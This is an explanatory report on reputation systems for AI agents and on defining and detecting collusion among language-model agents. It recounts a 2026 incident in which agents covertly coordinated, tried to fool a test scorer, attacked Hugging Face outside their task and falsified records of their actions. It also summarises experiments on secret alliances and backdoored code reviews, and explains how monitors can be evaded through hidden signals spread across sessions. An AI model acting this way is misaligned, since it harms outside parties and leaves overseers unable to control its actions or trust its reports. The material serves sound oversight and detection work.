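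If a payment review counted five times as much as a layout review, R4's score would drop to 0.94. That score describes its record better, but the drop comes only after the money is lost. To prevent the loss, the company has to notice beforehand that R4 has no record with payment code.

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue on these grounds against giving an agent a single score. They imagine two agents bidding to audit a program that handles $10 million. The first has done 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, according to automated tests. The second has done 50 debugging tasks with 88% success and 30 security audits with 85% success, and human experts checked the audits.

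If everything counts toward one score, the beta formula gives the first agent 0.92 and the second 0.86, so the first wins the job. If only expert-checked audits count, the second agent has 0.83 and the first has 0.5, the same as an agent with no record. Even ten audits by the first agent would add little if only an automated scanner had checked them, because an agent can learn to pass a scanner's checks without finding real flaws.

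Their design gives each agent a separate "reputation card" for every kind of work. Each card records the agent's success rate, how recent the evidence is and how strictly somebody checked it. A policy engine then uses the relevant card to choose an agent, set its access and decide how closely to check the result. It can also demand a larger deposit from an agent with little evidence on its card.

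AgentReputation is a proposal without experiments. It ranks an expert review above an automated test, but the hardest part, a method for deciding how many tests equal one review, is unfinished. An agent and the verifier who checks its work could also agree to cheat, so Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning verifiers at random. The original attack still works within one card, because an agent could audit thirty small programs honestly and then betray the owner of a large one. The company should therefore also limit the value of each job to a modest multiple of the largest one the agent has completed.

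### What honest newcomers pay

All these defences also burden honest agents with no record. The simplest is an entry fee for each new identity, but Friedman and Resnick show that no single fee suits everyone. In their example, losing a dollar hurts wealthy players only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee must exceed $100 to outweigh the 1 point that a wealthy player gains by cheating, but a poor player who expects 10 points from a lifetime of honest play won't pay that much to join. A fee that deters a well-funded attacker could likewise exclude a student whose agent is good. A refundable deposit is fairer, but somebody has to judge when an agent forfeits it.

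Requiring proof of payment for every rating would have removed nearly all the records in the ERC-8004 registries. On Base, only about 700 of the 122,798 records include it. Under this rule, a newcomer would need paying customers before it could get a rating, and an agent that works for free would never get one. The rule also stops fewer fakes than it seems to, because an attacker who pays its own agent $100 gets back all but the fees. If the marketplace keeps 5%, a false rating costs $5, which is much more than a quarter of a cent but may still be worth paying.

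A new agent needs more jobs to earn trust when each kind of work is scored separately. With the beta formula and no forgetting, an agent needs eight flawless jobs to reach a score of 0.9. If the company scores ten kinds of work separately, the agent needs 80 to reach 0.9 in all of them. Chishti and colleagues suggest letting new agents prove themselves on demonstration tasks or in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage. They leave the right balance to future experiments.

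Verifying sponsors is the most effective measure against Sybils and re-registration, because the record can then follow the sponsor. An established firm can be verified with one telephone call, but an individual developer may have no business registration to show, or may not want to reveal a name. To protect privacy, Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted issuer give each person a single "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each community. A blind signature lets the issuer certify the identifier without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Because each person gets only one, a cheat can't start over. Agents would need a version tied to their sponsor, since one firm may have good reasons to run hundreds of them. A single faulty agent could then damage the reputation of all the sponsor's other agents.

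The company in the example has only two outside firms to verify, so this is practical. It could give each new agent from a known firm the lowest score among that firm's current and recently retired agents, capped at the usual 500. A replacement for W6 would then start at 320 and gain nothing, while a new agent from a firm with a clean record would still start at 500. The AgentMesh draft fixes the starting score at 500, but the company can get the same effect with a trust ceiling that it raises as the agent completes supervised work.

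An agent from an unknown sponsor might start at 300 and have to earn 200 points before it could act unsupervised. AgentMesh's hourly decay would make this much harder. With 20 good jobs a day, the agent would gain 100 points and lose 48 to decay, so it would reach 500 in about four days. With ten good jobs a day, it would need 100 days. The company should switch off the decay for newcomers on probation, because otherwise it would mostly be testing how busy they are.

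## What counts as collusion, and whether agents do it unprompted

In each attack on a trust score so far, an owner wanted a better score for an agent. Agents can also work together without any owner's involvement, as when W2 puts a certain phrase in its comments and R1 approves the change without reading it. To build a monitor for this, the company has to decide what counts as collusion. A definition that is too loose makes every private message look suspicious, while one that is too strict misses agents that collude without messaging each other.

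*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying that the software has intentions. The same caution applies to words such as "believe" and "decide" when they describe agents.

### Three definitions

People commonly think of collusion as a secret, deliberate agreement that benefits its members at somebody else's expense. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, discuss a definition by Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) that drops the secrecy and the intent, because the harm is the same without them. What remains is joint gain at a victim's expense. Let π′ be the way the agents behave, π another way they could have behaved, and U an agent's payoff. Two or more agents collude if

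U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder

U(π′) < U(π) for every victim

The collusion is "strong" if π and π′ are also both stable, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark for testing collusion detectors. Under their definition, a group colludes if all its members have communicated with each other, directly or through other agents, and all then take a harmful action that goes with those communications. The operator decides which actions are harmful. The messages needn't be secret, and watching what another agent did earlier counts as communication. A stricter version also requires that the agents would not have acted harmfully without the messages. Rose and colleagues set it aside because checking it means replaying events with a message removed, which is often impossible.

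They use "coordination" more broadly, to mean agents all choosing an option that serves them at least as well when others choose it too. It requires neither messages nor a victim. For example, ten agents that settle on the same file format are coordinating.

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without agreeing to or communicating about it. Suppose two sellers offer the same item at whole-dollar prices, and each item costs them $6. Every day, a hundred buyers choose the lower price, or split evenly if the prices match. If both sellers charge $7, each earns $50 a day. If both charge $10, each earns $200. A seller that cuts its price to $9 gets all the buyers and earns $300 that day, but if the rival responds by dropping to $7, both will earn $50 a day from then on. Over three days, the seller would earn $400 by cutting its price and $600 if both stayed at $10, so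 each has a reason to keep the high price even if they never communicate.

*A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between tacit coordination, cartels that agents arrange in ordinary language, and collusion through hidden messages. Tacit coordination doesn't require instructions. Rose and colleagues cite work by Fish and colleagues (2024) in which pricing agents built on language models arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

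### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

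The agents were taking ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for work with other agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Some of the test's 898 tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

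On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared service that agents used to install software. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this improvised message board and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR, one agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's task but might produce information for the group.

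The agents put most of this work into fooling the test's automatic scorer. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way. They turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how flags were obtained, so the attack couldn't improve the agents' results.

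The attack began on 11 July. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then quickly joined. Many noted in their reasoning that the target was outside their task. One agent stopped for that reason, then continued after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and copied some private data and code before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

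OpenAI's technical report lists several occasions on which somebody could have recognised the coordination sooner.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
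| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brought down the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials found in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced after its breach | OpenAI connected the two cases and informed Hugging Face |

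The automatic alerts concerned network traffic, a failed service and credentials. Only the human investigations that followed uncovered the cooperation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that responders to the June alert found the message board and still let the test run. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July but first described the board publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

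OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the system would detect a different one.

METR's figures also have limits. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information, though METR says it would have noted any important removal that it couldn't describe. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications METR noticed were small trials, but better ones would be harder to find.

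### The definitions applied to three cases

The same three cases come out differently depending on the definition.

| Case | Joint gain at a victim's expense | Communication and harmful action | Tacit collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers with an honest private chat | Yes, if a writer whose bad code they reject counts as a victim | No | No |
| Two sellers whose prices converge | Yes | Yes, if they watch each other's prices and the operator counts high prices as harmful | Yes, if each keeps its price high because it expects the other to respond to a cut |
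| The Hugging Face incident | Doubtful | Yes | No, because the agents exchanged messages |

Suppose R1 and R3 discuss W5's latest change in a private chat, find a bug that each had missed alone, and reject the change. Their trust scores rise and W5's falls, so both inequalities hold and the honest reviewers count as colluders. To avoid this, the company has to decide whose losses count, and W5's loss from having bad code rejected shouldn't count. Rose and colleagues' definition avoids the problem because it requires a harmful action, and rejecting bad code isn't one.

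The victim-based definition works well for the sellers, because each earns $150 a day more at $10 than at $7, and the buyers together pay $300 more. Under the definition by Rose and colleagues, whether the sellers colluded depends on how they arrived at $10. If each watched the other's prices, they communicated. If both run on the same pricing model and it recommends $10 to each of them separately, they didn't communicate, although the buyers lose just as much. A competition authority would want to know about both cases.

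Rose and colleagues argue that the victim-based definition fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. The definition requires a payoff for each agent, but nobody knows whether a language model has consistent preferences to measure. Its victims must be agents in the game, while the harm in July fell on an outside company. It also divides the agents into fixed groups of victims and colluders, although an agent can change roles.

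Treating Hugging Face as another player would solve only part of the problem, because the definition also requires every colluder to gain. The attack could not raise any agent's test result, and METR found that some agents damaged their own chances to help the group. Rose and colleagues write that the collusion left no agent worse off, which is hard to reconcile with METR's account. If METR is right, the victim-based definition fits even less well, because some of those harmed were colluders.

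Their own definition requires only the messages and the attack, so it covers the roughly 700 agents that took part. About 500 others used the board but didn't join the attack, and whether they colluded depends on whether OpenAI counts their attempts to cheat on the test as harmful. The agent that resumed after "GO" may also meet the stricter definition, because it treated the message as authorisation in its reasoning.

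The company should probably start with the definition based on communication and harmful action, because it can list the outcomes it doesn't approve without estimating what an agent gains. However, W2 and R1 exchange messages every day for their work, so a monitor that ignored the link between the messages and the harm would also count as collusion any bug they both miss because they share a model. The company can sometimes apply the stricter version, which requires that link, by resending R1 the same change without W2's phrase. If R1 now rejects the change, the phrase probably made the difference, but the company should repeat the test because R1's answers can vary by chance.

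### Competing agents with secret tools

OpenAI's agents contacted each other without being told to, but training had probably encouraged it. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate in other settings, and it believes the unauthorised contact grew out of that training. OpenAI's monitoring also showed that severe cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more frequent during one of the model's training runs.

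Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied whether agents choose to collude under controlled conditions. Four agents play one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players gather apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five turns.

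An agent is then offered a secret tool, either a private channel to one partner or strategic hints for both partners. The basic offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepts must choose a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees. Neither agent is penalized for refusing. Zeng and Rudzicz made each offer 500 times to each of the four smallest models and 100 times to each of the other eight.

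| Model and offer | Accepted the private channel | Accepted the hints |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of the twelve models, tool described as unfair | 100% | 98–100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, tool described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, neutral description | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tool described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, neutral description | 100% | 49% |

Wording therefore mattered a lot for the two models that had refused. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other frontier models also accepted when the description was neutral. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered openly available tools that were fair to everyone, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused these as well. Its refusal of the unfair tools may thus reflect a reluctance to accept extra tools in that setting as much as an objection to unfairness.

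The instruction to maximise survival and points also affected some models. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints in 14% of cases instead of 100%, though it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. All the open models kept their earlier rates.

Accepting an offer of hints isn't collusion until a partner also agrees. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always declined. As a result, only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers to partners led to a working alliance.

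When an alliance formed around the private channel, each partner read the other's latest message and wrote a new one with every move. The partners wrote about what they could see, what they planned to do and what they promised each other. In Liar's Bar, for example, a player can gain an advantage by telling its partner which cards it holds and by not challenging the partner's bluffs. In the strategic hints, the experimenters instructed partners in Liar's Bar to challenge the other players but not each other, so the agents chose whether to accept the tool but were given the plan.

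Members of the alliances scored persistently higher than the other players. This evidence comes from four small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three random seeds per condition. The victim-based definition works here because a game scores every player, so anyone can see who gained and who lost.

### Saboteurs who choose their reviewers

*Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, a 2025 workshop paper, is closer to the company's situation. In its simulation, agents had an incentive to get code with a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) past review by other agents. The simulation ran for ten rounds with each of 90 random seeds. Six of the seven frontier models exploited the incentive and submitted impaired code in 34.9% to 75.9% of attempts. GPT-5 largely refused, submitting it in 10% of attempts or less.

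Submitting bad code is sabotage by one agent, so the evidence of collusion is the saboteurs' choice of reviewers. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families picked another saboteur 29.2% to 38.5% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. If W2 showed the same relative preference for R1, R1 would review about 37 to 48 of every 100 of W2's changes instead of 25.

The paper treats this as a sign of possible selective coordination. The caution is justified, because a saboteur might favour reviewers that approve a lot of code even if there is no understanding between them. In the company's case, W2 might also choose R1 for its quick answers. The preference still weakens the review, since bad code goes more often to reviewers likely to let it through.

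### From games and planted incentives to deployment

Agents may collude less readily at work than they did in these experiments. Bluffing is part of Liar's Bar, so a model may treat a secret alliance as a clever move and still refuse to deceive a real customer. In the code-review simulation, the experimenters gave the agents their reason to cheat. But companies can create similar incentives by accident, for example by using trust scores that reward W2 for approvals and R1 for speed.

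Tool descriptions in a real company are also more likely to resemble the neutral offer than the one that warned of unfairness, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals are less reassuring than they seem. But accepting a neutrally described private channel isn't clearly wrong, because honest agents need private channels for passwords and customer data. Zeng and Rudzicz nevertheless count refusal as the correct response throughout. The company could prohibit some uses of a channel, but Rose and colleagues cite a study by Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which prohibitions alone failed to prevent collusion when agents were under pressure to optimise.

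The Hugging Face incident involved a real target, and many agents recognised this and continued. But the conditions were unusual, with reduced safeguards, some impossible tasks and agents that used very large amounts of reasoning. OpenAI reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the system prompt and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. This is the company's own measurement, and it covers break-ins, not collusion. If 5% of runs had misbehaved before, a hundredfold drop would still leave one in 2,000, or 500 a month for a company with a million monthly runs.

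The figure of over 90% for agents joining the attack covers only agents that had already spent hours on a board devoted largely to cheating. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of the total, taking 20,000 as the minimum. But one agent's request for help was enough to start the board, so testing agents one at a time could suggest a low risk and miss how quickly the behaviour spreads once they can talk.

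Neither the experiments nor the incident shows how often agents collude in ordinary commercial work. In the earlier example, 2% of reviews were collusive, and about one in four alarms was correct from a monitor with 75% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. If only one review in a million were collusive, the company would have to investigate roughly 67,000 alarms to find one real case.

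## Detecting collusion from actions and messages

No single approval would reveal collusion between W2 and R1. If R1 approves a change without reading it and the change happens to be fine, the approval looks like a quick, competent review. The company has to look for patterns across many reviews, and it can find them only in events it has recorded.

### What to log

The log should record who wrote to whom, who approved or rejected what, and which agent and sponsor each instance belongs to. A monitor that checks instances one at a time can miss a plan divided among them. The company also needs records from outside its own systems. If W5 and R3 exchange messages on their firm's servers, the company can't see them unless its contract with the firm requires copies. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls cover.

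The log should also record rejections. If R1 approved 18 of W2's changes, the company can't judge that number without knowing how many R1 rejected. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law in the UK, has the same problem when it looks for suppliers that rig public tenders. The CMA's *Rigged bids real costs* (2026) calls losing bids crucial for finding suspicious patterns. The CMA also cites advice from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to record both successful and unsuccessful bids with an identifier for each firm.

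Even a large log can lack a field that investigators need. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the public records of a small German wiki that thousands of agents used as a message board in mid-2026. One type of event had no field for the agent or the page, so Murtuza couldn't use any of those events. Page names were also written differently in two of the files, so the first attempt to match 5,217 deletions to edits on the same pages found no matches. A corrected version found 3,969. The company should test its log by trying to trace a few known cases before it needs the log for an investigation.

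### A pair that approves too often

Suppose the company lets all ten agents both write and review code, and reviewers approve 60% of changes. W2 and R1 have reviewed each other's changes 20 times and approved 18 of them, when 12 would be typical. If every review had an independent 60% chance of approval, the probability of 18 or more approvals would be

190 × 0.6^18 × 0.4^2 + 20 × 0.6^19 × 0.4 + 0.6^20 = 0.0036

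The three terms cover 18, 19 and 20 approvals, and 190 is the number of ways to choose which two of the 20 reviews were rejections.

A probability of one in 277 looks damning, but the company noticed this pair because it stood out from the rest. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair had its own chance of producing a strange result. A simple correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, multiplies the probability by the number of pairs:

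45 × 0.0036 = 0.16

Even if all ten agents are honest, there is up to a 16% chance that at least one pair will look this suspicious. Most researchers would want a figure below 5% before calling the result significant. Under the original division of labour, there are only 24 pairs to consider, but the corrected figure is still 9%.

The correction doesn't clear W2 and R1 either. With 45 pairs, a pair needs 19 approvals in 20 to get below 5%. Two colluders that approve 90% of each other's changes would reach 19 only 39% of the time, so the test would miss most such pairs. The company can catch more of them by using the first 20 reviews to pick a suspect pair and the next 20 to test it. Because it then tests one pair instead of 45, it needs no correction, and 17 approvals are enough. The same colluders would reach 17 in 87% of cases.

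Both versions depend on the 60% base rate being right for this pair. W2 and R1 may write better code than the other agents, and two agents on one model may approve each other's work more often without having agreed to.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test uses the log itself to estimate what would appear by chance. It shuffles the names many times and counts how often the shuffled log looks as suspicious as the real one.

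Suppose R1 reviewed eight changes. It approved all four of W2's and one of the four from other writers. If R1 paid no attention to the writer, any four of the eight changes would be equally likely to be W2's. There are 70 ways to choose four changes from eight, and in five of them R1 approved all four changes. The probability that R1's five approvals would include all of W2's changes by chance is therefore 5/70, or about 7%.

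This test accounts for a lenient reviewer, because shuffling the writers' names leaves R1's number of approvals unchanged. But if W2's changes really were better, R1 would look suspicious for reviewing them correctly. The company could reduce this problem by shuffling names only among changes that did equally well in automated tests.

Larger logs have too many possible shuffles to list, so a computer tries a random sample. If none of 2,000 shuffles is at least as extreme as the real log, the usual formula gives a p-value of 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, because it counts the real log as one of the arrangements.

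Murtuza's first test of the wiki wrongly gave this result. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, had reported that agents describing themselves as OpenAI models made about 18,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. The agents shared answers to timed research tasks and a way around a network restriction. Murtuza tested whether pairs of edits made to the same page at around the same time came from different agents more often than chance would explain. But the program had already removed every pair in which both edits came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. A shuffle could only lower that number, so the test would have indicated coordination in almost any data.

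The corrected test gave the opposite result. Of 27,162 pairs of edits made within 24 hours of each other, 88.6% came from different agents, significantly fewer than in the shuffled versions. Typically, one agent made several edits in a row. Yet the agents were plainly coordinating, because 4,320 of the 13,692 edits contained the vocabulary they used to relay information. A company that checked only the timing of edits would have missed this. Murtuza cautions that a simple test has limited power with 606 agents to compare.

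Finding the relayed messages also took two attempts. The first search, for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply", matched only 33 edits. Murtuza then read a sample and found that the agents wrote "relay", "cohort" and "timer" instead.

Another problem was that busy pages inflated the number of pairs. Adding eight general pages, such as the front page, raised it from 27,162 to 556,513 because nearly every agent edited them. Similarly, if all ten of the company's agents regularly change one configuration file, that file could account for most of the pairs in a test.

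### Price and bid screens

Competition authorities have long looked for collusion in records of behaviour. They use screens, which the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022) defines as empirical methods that use data to evaluate markets and firms' behaviour in them and to identify patterns. Screens don't require access to the firms' messages.

One common screen tests for unusually stable prices. The OECD reports evidence that prices tend to be less variable and respond less to costs while a cartel is active. Suppose a seller charges $9, $11, $8, $12 and $10 in five successive weeks. The standard deviation is 16% of the average price. If the next five prices are $12, $12, $12.20, $11.80 and $12, that figure falls to about 1%. Such a change is worth investigating, especially if the seller's costs varied as much as before.

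Bid screens test for fake competition. Members of a cartel may agree on who will win a contract, and the others then submit bids, usually higher ones, that they expect to lose. A similar screen for code review could compare the time R1 spends reviewing each change with the change's length. If R1 spends more time on longer changes from every writer except W2, it may not be reading W2's code.

Harrington (2021), in *Cartel screening is for companies law firms and economic consultancies*, describes the best-known discovery, which happened by accident. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that traders on the Nasdaq stock exchange were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as 1/8 and 3/8. Prices then moved in eighths, so using only even eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. On 1,000 shares, a 25-cent gap costs $250, compared with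 $125 for a gap of one eighth.

According to the OECD (2023), most of the 16 public authorities that sent written contributions to a meeting in November 2022 used cartel screens or intended to, almost entirely for public procurement. The CMA has built a Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool, and names Spain, Portugal, Brazil and Korea among the countries that screen their tenders. It says this screening is working, but it also wants more data to screen, which gives it a reason to be optimistic.

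Cartels can try to avoid suspicious patterns, for example by adding random variation to their prices. Harrington argues that this generally reduces their profit, so many screens remain useful even against careful cartels. The OECD (2013) warns that a screen can raise false alarms and miss real cases, and that it can't prove a cartel by itself or distinguish an explicit agreement from tacit collusion. If two pricing agents both charge $10, a screen might show that the price is unusually stable but not how the agents arrived at it.

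### Colosseum

In real work, nobody knows exactly how well honest agents would have done. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses artificial tasks in which a computer can work out the reward for every combination of choices. The agents discuss their plans before acting. They divide software jobs among themselves in one task, schedule hospital patients and move supplies in another, and arrange meetings in the third.

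The main measure is regret, the reward lost through a poor choice. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and the most it could have earned if the others had acted as they did. The coalition's advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose the two agents in a coalition have regrets of 1 and 3, which average 2, and the other four agents have regrets of 4, 6, 5 and 5, which average 5. The coalition's advantage is the difference, 3. Nakamura and colleagues also measure the whole group's regret, which is the best possible total reward minus the actual total.

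A language model separately reads the agents' messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5. An auditor can use both measures to distinguish cases that would look the same with only one.

| Messages | Actions favour the coalition | Actions don't favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest collusion | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" |
| Look innocent | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

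In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel in addition to the public one. Their instructions did not encourage them to collude. Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models with and without the channel, and also told some pairs to maximise their joint reward.

| Change after adding the private channel | No instruction to favour the pair | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
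|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

According to the paper's abstract, most models showed a propensity to collude without being told to. The evidence from their actions is weak. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to gain or lose, 11 or more of the 19 would still gain about a third of the time. The average gain in advantage was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true average could easily be zero. The judge's scores rose reliably, by an average of 0.51 points. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the uninstructed collusion as mainly attempted, in messages but not in actions.

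They did find a significant gain for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, after increasing its number of test settings from 10 to 50. But they had picked that model for more testing because its first result was high, and they present the finding as exploratory.

Some of the messages may not have been collusive. In one example, an agent uses the private channel to claim a task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner choose a different one to avoid duplication, which an honest colleague might also do. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with people's. Three annotators rated 36 transcripts, and the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the annotators' median was 0.67 for a simple question about collusion, but 0.37 and 0.42 for questions about influencing or manipulating others.

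"Collusion on paper" also appeared in pairs that did have instructions to collude. Agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct planned to favour each other but often chose actions that didn't. In case other agents had been taking the best tasks, the experimenters let the colluders choose first, but the pair still passed over better choices and made no significant gain.

Judge scores are therefore a poor guide to results. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in judge score and the change in advantage was −0.24 without an instruction to collude and −0.14 with one. Neither is statistically significant, and with only 19 models the true correlation could be moderately negative or slightly positive. If the company ranked its agents by how suspicious their messages looked, it would have no good reason to expect the most damaging agents to be at the top.

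Monitoring the group's overall performance can also fail to reveal collusion. In the hospital task, some coalitions were told to benefit themselves without reducing the total. When such a coalition included the agent that distributes supplies, it usually gained an advantage while the group's regret stayed at its normal level. A coalition of ordinary departments had less control and did worse. This is a good reason to pay the closest attention to agents that control something everybody needs, such as the reviewer whose approval releases the payment code.

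Two countermeasures worked in these tests. When another model read the private channel and posted any sign of collusion publicly, the average advantage of pairs told to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42. In the meeting task, colluders spread false claims that a colleague was unavailable. Giving every agent that colleague's real calendar reduced acceptance of the claims from 8 cases in 40 to none.

Colosseum would be hard to apply directly to the company's agents. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which agents form the coalition, but the company would have to check all 45 pairs and correct for making that many comparisons. Code review also has no known best outcome, though the company could plant some changes with known bugs and see which reviewers catch them. The private channel gave agents more room to communicate as well as secrecy, and the experiment can't fully separate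 the two effects.

### Detectors for agents that hide their signals

Agents might hide their coordination in ordinary text, which is called steganography. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector that uses only what an outsider can observe. It combines five signs that a hidden message might exist, without trying to decode the message.

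| Signal | Possible sign in code review |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between an agent's output and a later result | The wording of W2's comments predicts R1's verdict |
| Shuffled identities | R1's verdicts depend on who wrote the change |
| Unusual word frequencies | W2 uses certain phrases more than similar agents do |
| Timing | R1 always approves a fixed time after W2 posts a comment |
| Tool calls | R1 opens the same irrelevant file before each approval |

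Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If R1 approves half of W2's changes, and those are exactly the ones that contain a certain phrase, the phrase carries one bit of information about the verdict. If R1 approves equally often with and without the phrase, the phrase carries no information about the verdict.

A classifier turns the five signals into one score. To set the alarm threshold, Ghanem runs the detector on episodes known to be honest. If ten of 1,000 such episodes score above the threshold, the false-alarm rate is about 1%. The rate will stay near 1% only if later honest work resembles those episodes, so the company would have to repeat the procedure after giving its agents a new tool.

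The detector has no measured error rates yet. Ghanem describes the experiments in detail, including an opponent that keeps changing its code to avoid detection, but labels the numbers in the results tables as placeholders. An earlier detector, Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025), also relies on mutual information and needs no access to the models. By Ghanem's account, its tests covered a fixed family of hiding methods and agents without tools. Ghanem plans to run this type of detector for comparison, but those results are also placeholders.

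Ghanem's most solid contribution is a mathematical limit. It applies to every monitor that sees only the agents' outward behaviour, and follows from standard results in statistics:

recall ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the KL divergence between honest and collusive behaviour, the same kind of measure that AgentMesh uses to detect sudden changes. Suppose W2 normally starts half its comments with "Fix" and half with "Fixed", but shifts to 45% and 55% to send signals. Then ε is about 0.005 per comment, and √(0.005/2) is 0.05. A monitor that sees a single comment and has a 1% false-alarm rate can therefore have a recall of at most 6%, whatever detection method it uses.

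Evidence adds up over time. If the comments are independent, 100 of them give an ε of 0.5 and raise the ceiling to 51%. With 1,000 comments, the formula no longer sets any limit. A monitor that sees only 25 of the first 100 has a ceiling of 26%. The company should keep long records and link them to stable identities, because a monitor that starts over with each session loses the earlier evidence. Ghanem identifies spreading a message across several sessions as a practical way to evade current methods.

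An agent can also stay hidden by signalling less, because sending more information generally requires a larger departure from normal behaviour. A cartel makes a similar trade-off when it gives up profit to look competitive. But useful collusion may need very little information. W2 only has to tell R1 whether to skip a review, which takes one bit per change.

### What a monitor can miss in the text

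A monitor that relies on conversation alone is severely limited. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) notes that such a monitor can in principle always be fooled, because agents can hide information in ordinary-looking text. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues found in *Who Else Is In?* (2026) that even monitors with the full public conversation missed many of the first contacts between agents looking for a partner.

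Colluding agents sometimes write almost nothing about their coordination. In one set of tests that Rose and colleagues used, the agents put it into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so even a perfect reader of the transcripts would have had direct evidence in fewer than 1% of episodes.

Text monitoring is still useful, because agents often don't try to hide what they are doing. The agents on the German wiki wrote openly about relays and timers, and those that attacked Hugging Face assigned each other work on a message board. In both incidents, anyone who had found the messages could have read the plans.

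## Detecting collusion from a model's internal activations

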